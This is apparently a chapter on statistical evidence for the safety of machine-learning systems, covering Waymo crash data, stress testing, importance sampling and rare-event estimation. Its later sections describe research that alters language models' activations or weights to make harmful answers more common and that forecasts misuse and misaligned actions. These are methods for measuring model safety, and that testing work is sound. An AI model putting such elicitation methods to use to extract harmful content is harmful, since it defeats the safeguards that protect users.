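Both calculations also assume that the car and the way people use it stay the same. The safety engineer Phil Koopman objected in the discussion that this is normally false, and Strigini accepts the objection. The calculations are still a useful check, because a claim that fails even under these ideal conditions is certainly too strong.

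### What driverless miles support by late 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, with trained people ready to take over. That project became Waymo, which has now passed 300 million autonomous miles (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). The most detailed figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas of the United States through June 2026. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

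| Crashes, whoever was at fault | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 58 | −95% |

Chance does not plausibly explain differences this large. Only three crashes involved serious injuries, but even for these the exact 95% interval for the expected count is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is at least about 85% if the human figure is right.

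Results for individual cities are less certain. Three of the five areas had no crashes with serious injuries, and for each of these the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate of such crashes.

| Area | Million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
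| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the limit is far below the human rate. The Austin result is borderline. With the two-sided interval, its limit would be about 0.18, slightly above the human rate. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash, so the absence of such crashes there is weak evidence by itself.

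Waymo calculated these comparisons itself, though from crash reports that the law requires. In an independent study, *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the same federal reports but decided for themselves which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police. IIHS, the insurers' institute that carried out the study, announced the results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The institute couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

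The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the national rate of 2013, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and doesn't report them separately. Passing 275 million miles isn't enough either, because that figure requires a record without any deaths. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August 2026 after another car struck him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Waymo's comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, so this death would count. A record with one death would need 435 million miles to support the same claim, and each further death would raise that number.

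Waymo may soon have driven enough miles to show that it is safer than human drivers. The 11 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's table are for a car that is only 20% safer. If Waymo's true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing that it is safer. Waymo (2026) put its total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so it drove roughly 50 million in the following three months. At that pace, it could reach 580 million in 2028.

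The national death rate is a poor benchmark for this fleet. It includes deaths on motorways and country roads, while Waymo's published comparison covers only city streets in places with little snow. The units also differ. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a single fleet's crashes with a national rate per mile can therefore make the fleet look worse than it is.

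Waymo's own human benchmark avoids the mismatch in units and adjusts for where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Empty cars may also account for some of the reduction in injuries. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. But airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in the car, fell by as much as injuries did.

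The miles come from many versions of the software, so they describe Waymo's average record and can't show that next month's version is equally safe. They support the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than average human drivers on city streets in the same areas. They don't yet support claims about deaths alone or about driving in snow.

### The curse of rarity

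The calculations so far have treated crashes as a single kind of event, but to improve a system, developers also need examples of the many situations that lead to crashes. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) use the phrase "curse of rarity" for events so improbable that most available data contain little information about them. They find the same problem in diagnosing rare diseases and in checking aircraft collision-avoidance systems.

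The curse of rarity differs from the older "curse of dimensionality", which concerns the number of possible combinations. Twenty conditions with three levels each make about 3.5 billion combinations, so any realistic dataset lacks examples of most of them. This may not matter if the missing combinations resemble ones in the training data. Rarity causes trouble even with only two kinds of situation, if one is dangerous and hardly ever occurs.

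Dangerous encounters in driving are both rare and varied. Suppose one encounter in 10,000 is dangerous, and dangerous encounters come in 1,000 equally common kinds. A collection of 10 million encounters would then include about 1,000 dangerous ones, an average of one per kind, but about 37% of the kinds would be missing. To get an average of 30 examples of each kind, the developer would need 300 million encounters. Real kinds are not equally common, so collecting 30 examples of the rarest would take far more encounters.

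Liu and Feng also show how rarity affects learning. During training, a procedure repeatedly estimates which way to adjust the model's numbers, and each example contributes to the estimate. They consider a case in which the contributions of ordinary examples average out to zero but still add noise. If critical examples make up a share ρ of the data, and ordinary examples are just as noisy as critical ones, then

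variance using all examples ≥ (1 / ρ) × variance counting only critical examples

If one example in a million is critical, ignoring the noise from the others reduces the variance at least a millionfold. The assumption of equal noise is strong. Liu and Feng consider it most plausible at the start of training, and it probably becomes less plausible once a model handles ordinary scenes well and needs little adjustment for them.

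The formula also assumes that someone can recognise the critical examples, and those examples still have to be collected. Crashes alone aren't enough, because a near miss that the car handled well is also informative. Not all footage of a crash is useful either, since the first minute of a recording that ends in one may contain nothing unusual.

The paper describes self-driving cars as significantly less safe than human drivers, which is no longer true of Waymo in the cities where it operates. But its argument about rarity doesn't depend on that claim, and safer cars produce fewer crashes to learn from.

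### Known rare cases and unlisted ones

Developers know about many rare cases, such as a closed road or a child running out from behind a van. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a June 2026 recall of Waymo cars over closed roads. Developers can look up how often a known situation occurs, and stage it or search for more examples. If it arises once in 10,000 uses, 100 tests of it without a failure limit its contribution to about 3 failures in a million uses, provided the tests are typical of how it occurs. Random sampling would take a million uses to establish the same limit.

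Testers can't stage a test for a situation nobody has thought of. A representative sample has an advantage here, because random selection doesn't require the tester to know what might go wrong. After 10,000 sampled uses without a failure, the upper limit of 3 in 10,000 applies to all kinds of failure combined, including those nobody listed. A list of staged cases, however long, doesn't provide such a limit.

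The total failure rate doesn't show how many different faults cause it. Suppose two systems each fail once in 20,000 uses. All of the first system's failures come from one situation, while the second system's come from 1,000 different situations, each responsible for one failure in 20 million uses. A representative test of 100,000 uses would show about five failures in either system. In the first, all five would come from the same fault, and fixing it would eliminate the failures. In the second, all five would almost certainly come from different faults, and fixing them would reduce the failure rate by only 0.5%.

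The tester can distinguish the two systems by checking whether failures repeat. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the number of kinds seen exactly once:

chance that the next failure is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / failures seen

This gives 0 out of 5 for the first system and 5 out of 5 for the second. Five failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the result depends on how finely the tester divides failures into kinds. Failures may seem to repeat if "pedestrian at night" counts as one kind, but every failure may seem new if the tester also separates them by clothing, posture and street lighting.

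## Searching for rare cases and estimating how often they occur

When rare critical cases would take too long to turn up in a random sample, testers can write such cases themselves or have a program search a simulator for them. The share of failures among these cases is not the failure rate in use, because the selection favoured dangerous ones. To estimate that rate, testers also need to know how often such cases occur in use.

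### Building a stress set

A stress set is a collection of test cases chosen because they are dangerous or difficult. Engineers usually start with hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could do harm. They then use each component's role in those hazards to derive its safety requirements from those of the whole system, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes for machine learning.

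Suppose a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. If the car brakes at 7 m/s², it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 16 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, to find the person and start braking. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the detector has about one second, or ten images from a camera that records ten a second. Finding the person within ten images is therefore a requirement that the detector either meets or fails. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) discusses a similar system and lists the pedestrian's size and clothing, the lighting and the weather as factors that could make it break a safety requirement. A tester can vary each of these when staging the scene.

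More cases come from accident records and people who know the work. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that looks up real crashes resembling the current simulated scene and uses them to guide how the other road users behave. Accident records mostly show how human drivers fail, though, so they can miss failures that only software would make.

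In *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021) argue that machine-learning developers should rely much more on designed cases. They object that an average score gives every example the same weight, ignores the context and treats all errors alike. A stop-sign detector's score, for instance, doesn't depend on whether there were cyclists near the sign. Similarly, a car's misclassifying a pedestrian counts as one error, the same as misclassifying a can in the street. Matching the test data to the place of use doesn't solve this, and they think the focus on matching discourages developers from looking for unusual cases with severe effects.

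Their alternative comes from software engineering. Testers write down each case with the behaviour they expect and a criterion for passing, rank failures by severity, and keep adding cases. They also test components together, because errors can compound in ways that separate tests miss. Rostamzadeh and colleagues want developers to publish which tests a model passed and failed.

The paper reports no experiments, but System A in the earlier comparison supports its main point. A random test of 10,000 uses would probably have shown none of A's critical failures. The system fails half the time in the rare situation that causes them, so staging that situation ten times would have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one failure.

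*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that traditional software testing assumes that a program behaves the same way every time and that testers can define the right output. Neither assumption holds for machine-learning systems, so a tester has to run each case several times and decide in advance how many failures are acceptable.

### A driving test with a pass mark

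*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress set modelled on the human driving test. It covers 14 skills, such as responding to a car that cuts in. For that skill, the team took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and ranked the possible cases by how hard the car would have to brake. They left out cases that need almost no braking or in which a crash is unavoidable, and sampled the hardest of the rest most densely. Each case is run three times, and the car fails the skill if it has a single collision.

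*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed the simulation tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs. It also failed left turns across oncoming traffic, though it collided in only 2.6% of those runs. That result might have looked acceptable if it had been reported as 97.4% accuracy.

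A pass is harder to interpret. The software had no collisions in 150 runs, three for each of 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk. By the rule of three, it could still fail in up to 2% of such cases if all the runs were independent, or up to 6% if the repeats add no information. The team claims 95% confidence that a system that passes has the skill. This assumes that a car that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones.

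A fault the team found in the same software casts doubt on that assumption. At a small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck after another vehicle edged in, but only when the two were in particular relative positions. A grid of test cases could easily have skipped those positions.

The roundabout fault also illustrates the main objection to stress sets, which is that they contain only the cases someone thought to include. The team found the fault by letting the software drive whole laps in simulated traffic. Rostamzadeh and colleagues recommend having people with different perspectives help write the test cases and expanding the set over time. This should help with foreseeable hazards, such as a wheelchair user in the road, but it probably wouldn't have led anyone to list the exact positions where the software's route planning failed.

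### From a stress set to a failure rate

Suppose a hazard occurs once in 10,000 uses, and the system fails in 20 of 1,000 simulated instances of it. The hazard's contribution to the failure rate is

(1 / 10,000) × (20 / 1,000) = 2 failures per million uses

Direct sampling would need about 10 million uses to show 20 such failures, because the hazard would arise 1,000 times in that many uses. The tester could run 1,000 simulations instead only because they already knew how often the hazard occurs.

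If that frequency is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimated failure rate is wrong by the same factor. The exact 95% interval for 20 failures in 1,000 is about 1.2% to 3.1%, which gives 1.2 to 3.1 failures per million uses. But if the hazard occurs once in 1,000 uses, the true rate is about 20 per million. Running more simulations would narrow the interval without correcting this error.

The simulated instances also have to be typical of the hazard. Suppose the hazard is a child running into the road, and every simulated child appears suddenly from behind a van. If half of the real children are visible for several seconds first, and the car always stops for those, the hazard actually contributes one failure per million uses instead of the estimated two.

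With several hazards that don't overlap, the tester adds up their contributions. The figures here are invented.

| Hazard | Occurrences per million uses | Failures in simulated instances | Failures per million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs into the road | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| Road closed for repairs | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 |
| Vehicle on the wrong side of the road | 1 | 60% | 0.6 |

The system does worst with vehicles on the wrong side of the road, but closed roads cause most of the failures. The total is 12.6 failures per million uses. It excludes hazards missing from the list, so it is only a minimum even if every figure in the table is right.

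Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, develop a general form of this calculation. They divide the operational design domain into situations, estimate how often each occurs and how often the component fails in it, and track the uncertainty in both estimates. For a pass-or-fail outcome, the usual version of their formula gives an uncertainty of 2 / (n + 2) after n observations. That is 20% after 8 observations and 0.2% after 998, so the result shows which situations have hardly any evidence. When they applied the method to a detector trained on road images, it exposed weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

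Their way of combining conditions multiplies the separate probabilities as if the conditions were independent. In the earlier table of eight combinations, this would understate the contribution of the most dangerous combination by a factor of five.

### How importance sampling works in a simulator

The hazard calculation requires a list of hazards. With a simulator that generates whole traffic scenes at realistic frequencies, a tester can estimate the total crash rate without one. The difficulty is the number of runs. To estimate a probability p with a relative error of ε, direct sampling needs about

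1 / (p × ε²)

runs. For a crash that happens in one run in 100,000 and a relative error of 10%, that is 10 million runs. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI models, also puts the number at around 10 million for this probability and error.

Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change, with the same kind of weights that correct a mismatched test set. Suppose the driver ahead brakes hard in one simulated trip in 1,000, and the tested car crashes in 1% of those trips. The crash rate is one in 100,000 trips. The tester changes the simulator so that the driver ahead brakes hard in half of all trips. In 10,000 trips, there are about 5,000 with hard braking and 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

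50 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

Direct sampling would need 5 million trips to show 50 crashes.

The method becomes unstable if the tester has made the wrong kind of case more common. Suppose one crash also happens in a trip without hard braking. Its weight is 0.999 / 0.5, or about 2, which is about 1,000 times the weight of each of the other crashes. That single crash would raise the estimate from 1 to 21 in 100,000. If it had not occurred in the sample, the tester would have had no warning that such crashes were possible.

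### The 2018 driving experiments

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied importance sampling to a complete driving system. They simulated about two kilometres of a Californian motorway with five other vehicles. Their procedure had a program find out which behaviour to make more common:

1. Train simulated drivers to imitate human drivers in recorded motorway traffic. These drivers, together with a range of starting positions and speeds, form the base model.
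2. Run the tested car among them many times, and record how close in time it came to a collision in each run.
3. Pick out the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
4. Adjust the positions, speeds and driving styles so that runs like these become more common, within limits that keep the drivers reasonably human.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then draw a final sample and weight each dangerous run by how likely it was under the base model compared with the adjusted one.

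The adjusted simulator produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the base model. Its vehicles tended to box the car in, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The choice of safety measure also influenced what the search found. The search produced many sideswipes because the team measured time to collision from the car's centre, which made sideswipes count as especially dangerous.

The actual saving was smaller, because finding the adjustments also took simulations. For a controller that didn't use camera images, the team used 500,000 runs for adjustment. Judging by the published standard errors, the next 100,000 runs gave estimates as precise as those from about 95,000 to 360,000 ordinary runs, depending on how the team defined danger. Adjustment therefore took more runs than it saved, although the team was also using this controller to tune the method. For a camera-based controller,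 adjustment took 20,000 runs. The next 50,000 were as precise as about 150,000 to 190,000 ordinary runs for the three rarest levels of danger, but only as precise as about 25,000 for the fourth.

O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated probability is meaningful only if the base model is realistic, but add that the search can still find dangerous situations efficiently when the model is somewhat wrong. A developer can therefore use a rough traffic model to find problems to fix, but needs a realistic one to publish a crash rate. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) criticises this line of work for commonly assuming simplified traffic models, which can make the simulations less realistic.

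### From motorway scenes to whole trips

The Michigan researchers who designed the 14-skill driving test also built a simulator for whole trips. The simulated drivers occasionally overlook a nearby vehicle for a while, as people do. The team adjusted how often such errors happen until the simulated crashes resembled real ones in frequency and type. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence of realism than it appears, because the team had tuned the simulator to crash statistics.

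At each moment, the program ranks the vehicles around the tested car by the threat they pose. For each manoeuvre a vehicle could make, it multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that it would cause a crash, then adds up the products for that vehicle. The program makes the vehicle with the highest total perform dangerous manoeuvres more often, while the others drive normally, and weights the results to correct for the increase.

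In about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track, Autoware.Universe had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults without a list to guide the search. The car got stuck at the roundabout, a fault its developers later fixed, and it kept going when it had right of way even if other drivers were clearly not going to stop. It also stopped in the middle of a junction because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on, a limitation already documented in the software's manual.

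The search for faults was convincing, but the crash rate is a poor test of the method. A crash every 330 miles isn't rare, and ordinary simulation could have measured it. The team also gave the software the true positions of all vehicles, so the estimate leaves out perception errors. *TeraSim* (2025), an earlier paper on the same simulator, reported 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles for the same software and 1.86 per million miles for human drivers. Those figures make the software's crash rate about 2,200 times the human rate instead of 1,000 times, and more than half of the difference comes from the lower human crash rate.

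Commercial systems fail much less often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how a self-driving truck's planning software responded when a car cut in front of the truck. They added random errors to the truck's perception of the car's position. In 2,000 ordinary simulations, the truck never hit the car. They then tried two methods of searching for errors that cause collisions, both of which favour likely errors over unlikely ones.

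The first method, adaptive stress testing, trains a program by rewarding it for causing collisions. It caused a collision in about 95% of 300 runs, but nearly all the collisions followed one pattern. The second method repeatedly generates sets of errors, keeps the most dangerous ones and learns to produce more like them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and came from errors that were much more likely to occur. In four of the nine, the truck couldn't have braked hard enough to avoid the car, and the other five were failures of the planner.

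The figures of 95% and nine in 300 don't estimate how often the planner would crash on the road, because both searches chose the errors in order to cause crashes. The team also used a deliberately pessimistic sensor model, meant to be at least as bad as any sensor that meets the specification, instead of measuring a real sensor's errors. The searches do show that the planner can fail, and how.

### Rare answers from language models

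A language model can give different answers to the same request, so a harmful answer can be rare even when the request is common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, that answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

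To avoid so much sampling, the team altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues changed the model's weights instead in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), and tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion.

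These methods estimate the chance of a harmful answer to a particular request. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change that chance by several orders of magnitude. A tester who wants to estimate how often harmful answers occur in use therefore still needs to know which requests people send and how they phrase them.

### Subset simulation

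Subset simulation breaks a very small probability into a chain of larger ones. A tester defines a series of increasingly severe events, F₁ to Fₘ, each of which includes the next, and Fₘ is the failure of interest. Then

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(Fₘ given Fₘ₋₁)

Each factor might be about 0.1, which takes far fewer runs to estimate than a probability of one in 10,000. Engineers have used the method since Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published it in 2001. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of industrial testing of self-driving systems, practitioners already use similar techniques but find them hard to apply when a scenario has many variables.

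In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, presented RareTrap, which applies the method to language models. One of the behaviours they studied is running on far too long, which wastes computing power. They measured length in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they estimated the chance of a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

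1. They sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the responses had at least 878 tokens.
2. They kept the 100 prompts behind those responses and made small random changes to them. They accepted a changed prompt only if its response also reached 878 tokens, and otherwise kept the previous version. This gave a new set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth of the responses had at least 1,719 tokens.
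3. They repeated the process from 1,719 tokens. The longest tenth now had at least 8,118.
4. They repeated it from 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000.

The estimate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about one prompt in 3,000. The process took 3,700 evaluations, 1,000 in the first step and 900 new ones in each of the others. With 3,700 random prompts, the team could have expected to see just one such response.

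If the prompts within each step were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need roughly 100,000 prompts to match that. RareTrap actually saves fewer prompts than this suggests, because many prompts in the later steps are slight variations on one another and so carry less information. The team ran RareTrap five times on each of four cases where direct sampling was practical, and the average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from direct sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities that these comparisons covered.

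The one-in-3,000 figure applies only to RareTrap's artificial prompts. The program draws 200 random numbers, converts them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, and sends the resulting text, which need not make sense, to the model under test. Sonnet's provider blocked 73% of the initial prompts with a safety filter. Eshra and colleagues say readers should treat the probabilities "as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

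The measured rate depends heavily on which small model's vocabulary is used to build the prompts. Nemotron Nano 9B ran on past 20,000 tokens for 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but for only 0.9% of prompts built from that of Qwen3-0.6B. Researchers can still use RareTrap to compare models on the same artificial prompts. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting ran on about 39 times as often as Sonnet, though the ratio may differ with real users.

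Subset simulation also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Response length works well because a response has to pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. *SCARCE* points out that there is no natural score of this kind for breaches of a model's safety policy, and proposes learning one from data. Even a gradual score can mislead, because a search that focuses on near misses between cars will be poor at finding a fault that makes a car swerve off an empty road.

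### Forecasting from the highest scores

The simulation methods run until they have produced enough failures to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, instead presents a way to forecast failures that may not have appeared in testing at all. The method starts with the chance that each query elicits an unwanted behaviour, such as giving dangerous information. If that chance is one in a million, a single attempt will almost certainly not show the behaviour, but the researchers can often calculate the chance from the probabilities that the model assigns to its next words.

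As the number of queries grows, the riskiest one among them tends to have a higher chance of eliciting the behaviour. The team uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, to predict how fast it rises. They convert each chance p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The theory suggests that the highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries, will fall roughly on a straight line. The team fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

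Suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has a one in 100 million chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in a million chance. The exponent has shrunk from −8 to −6, which is three-quarters of its previous size. If the straight-line trend continues, each further tenfold increase in queries also multiplies the exponent by three-quarters. The forecast is then 10^−4.5 (about one in 32,000) for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 10^−3.375 (about one in 2,400) for the riskiest in 100,000.

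The team can also forecast the chance that at least one query leads to the behaviour, which can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of leading to the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

When the team used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider set of tests, which used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000, the share was 72%. The average error in the wider tests was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With only ten points to fit, one unusual query can change the slope a lot.

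Most of the misuse tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful text. This is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts were also fairly accurate in a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term. Forecasts of whether models would choose misaligned actions were even more accurate, but those tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

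The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which was true by design in the experiments. For each kind of dangerous information, a language model wrote 100,000 queries from a single instruction, and the team divided them into a small test set and a larger set that stood in for deployment. This is another random split of a single pool, so the 86% is evidence that the line's predictions work for more queries from the same source, but not that they would work for queries from real users.

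Suppose one real request in 10,000 is of a kind that the query-writing model never produces, and the tested model misbehaves on 1% of those requests. Then 90 million real requests would lead to about 90 such failures. None of them would affect the forecast, however many queries the query-writing model supplied.

Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or from a small trial release. That would remove much of the mismatch, but they note that people who want to misuse a model may change their queries in response to how it behaves.

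## Deciding what may be claimed and checking it after release

A developer about to release a system may have a held-out score, results from another site, a list of staged hazards that the system handled and a simulated failure rate. Each supports a different claim, so it helps to write the claim down first. A claim like "On lit town streets, the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians" is specific enough to compare with the evidence, unlike "The detector is 98% accurate", which is too vague to check.

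### Matching claims to evidence

| Test data | Claim it can support | Claim it can't support | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | The model works on new examples from the same source | It works equally well where people will use it | A model still scores well when given only the background or a heading |
| External set | The model works at one other place or time | It works everywhere else | Both places share devices, labelling habits or a misleading proxy |
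| Sample of use | The system fails at about this rate with current users | It will do as well with later users, or in situations too rare for the sample | The rate changes from week to week, or the model recognises the test |
| Stress set | The system handles the listed hazards | It rarely fails in use | Failures in use match nothing on the list |
| Rare-event estimate | The failure rate is about this high if the assumed frequencies are right | Failures that the simulator can't produce are also rare | One or two cases supply most of the estimate |

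Different kinds of evidence can be checked against each other. The three road hazards in the earlier invented table caused 12.6 failures per million uses. If that were the true total, a random sample of a million uses would usually contain between about 6 and 20 failures. If it contained 40, the table would be missing some hazards or its assumed frequencies would be wrong.

### Why typical and stress cases need separate scores

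Suppose a developer tests two versions of a system on 10,000 typical cases and 1,000 dangerous ones, and pools the results into one score.

| | Typical cases wrong | Dangerous cases wrong | Pooled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 200 (2%) | 400 (40%) | 5.5% |
| Version 2 | 100 (1%) | 500 (50%) | 5.5% |

Both versions have a pooled error of 5.5%, although Version 2 fails more often in dangerous situations. The pooled error depends on how many cases of each type the developer happened to collect. With another 1,000 dangerous cases, Version 1's would rise to 8.3% without any change in the system. Because dangerous cases make up 9% of the test and far less of real use, the pooled error is neither the error rate in use nor the failure rate in dangerous situations.

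The hazard calculation described earlier avoids this problem because it multiplies each failure rate by how often its situation occurs in use. If nobody knows those frequencies, the developer should report the two scores separately.

### From a component's score to the safety of the system

A test score usually describes one component, such as the part of a car's software that finds pedestrians. The harm that its failures cause depends on the rest of the system:

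harmful failures per trip = times the component is needed × chance that it fails × chance that the other safeguards then fail too

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) works backwards from a safety target to the score a component needs. The example is a system that warns pilots when an aircraft on the ground approaches a no-entry sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 camera images, and the system warns the pilots if the network finds it in at least six.

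The target, which comes from earlier work on the same system, allows 4 missed warnings in 10,000 flights. Since an aircraft passes two of these signs per flight on average, the system may miss 2 signs in 10,000. If an aircraft passed 20 signs per flight, the system could miss only 2 in 100,000.

Because the pilot is also looking for the signs, aviation engineers rate a failed warning as "minor". This rating sets a lenient target of about one failure in 1,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion hours for the most dangerous failures. If the system had to stop the aircraft without a pilot's help, it would need a much stricter target.

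As with separately written programs, a second safeguard helps less if it fails at the same times as the first. Suppose the pilot overlooks one sign in 1,000 and the system misses 2 in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both will miss one sign in 5 million. But if one sign in 5,000 is in thick fog, where the pilot and the system each miss half of the signs, both will miss about one sign in 20,000, which is 250 times as often, even though their overall miss rates are unchanged.

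Next, Pai works out how often the network may fail on a single image. The system misses a sign if the network misses it in seven or more of the 12 images. If the network misses 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of this is

sum for k = 7 to 12 of C(12, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹²⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00005

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. A network that misses one image in ten would therefore miss only one sign in 20,000, which is four times better than the target. If the system required nine detections instead of six, the same network would miss 2.6% of signs. The score on single images means little without the rule that turns detections into warnings.

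The result also depends on misses being independent from one image to the next. Suppose one sign in 100 is so faded that the network misses it in every image. The network could still miss 10% of images overall, but the system would miss at least 1% of signs, or 50 times the target. Pai points out that a trained network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its failure rate depends on which images it receives. At an airport with a faded sign, the network might fail on every flight.

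The system could tolerate a miss rate of up to 12.4% per image, but Pai sets the pass mark at 10% to leave room for sampling error. Using a formula that holds for any error rate, Pai calculates that the test then needs 26,393 independent images from a representative sample. For rates near 10%, the usual approximation gives about 6,800 images with the same margin and confidence. Testing the system on whole approaches to signs would avoid assuming that images are independent, but reaching the same confidence would take about 34,500 approaches without a missed warning.

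Some errors matter more than others. If the network misses the sign in the first three images but finds it in the next nine, the pilot still gets a warning. A false alarm has different consequences from a missed sign, so it needs its own target. Pai found that an earlier safety assessment listed false warnings as a malfunction but wrongly treated missing warnings as equivalent to the system being off or broken. A warning can also be missing when all the equipment is working.

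### When the evidence falls short

A developer with too little evidence for a broad claim can narrow the operational design domain (ODD) and make a smaller claim. Waymo did this in May 2026, when it recalled its driving software over a fault in how its cars responded to flooded lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes how cars on faster roads might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. According to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026), Waymo changed the scope of its operations while it worked on a permanent fix.

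Narrowing the ODD works only if the system or its operator can tell where the limit is. A company can keep its cars off the roads when the forecast is for heavy rain, but a rule against driving on flooded roads is useless if the car can't recognise them. Restrictions can also move the risk elsewhere. Cars barred from freeways will drive more on city streets, where there are more pedestrians.

Another option is a fallback, such as referring a difficult scan to a radiologist or having a car stop and signal a person for help. The system has to detect when it needs help, and it can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Suppose a program misreads 5% of scans, and the scans it refers to a radiologist include 60% of its mistakes. The other 40% of its mistakes, which make up 2% of all scans, will go unchecked, and the radiologist will make some mistakes too. Stopping can also be dangerous,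 for instance in a freeway lane.

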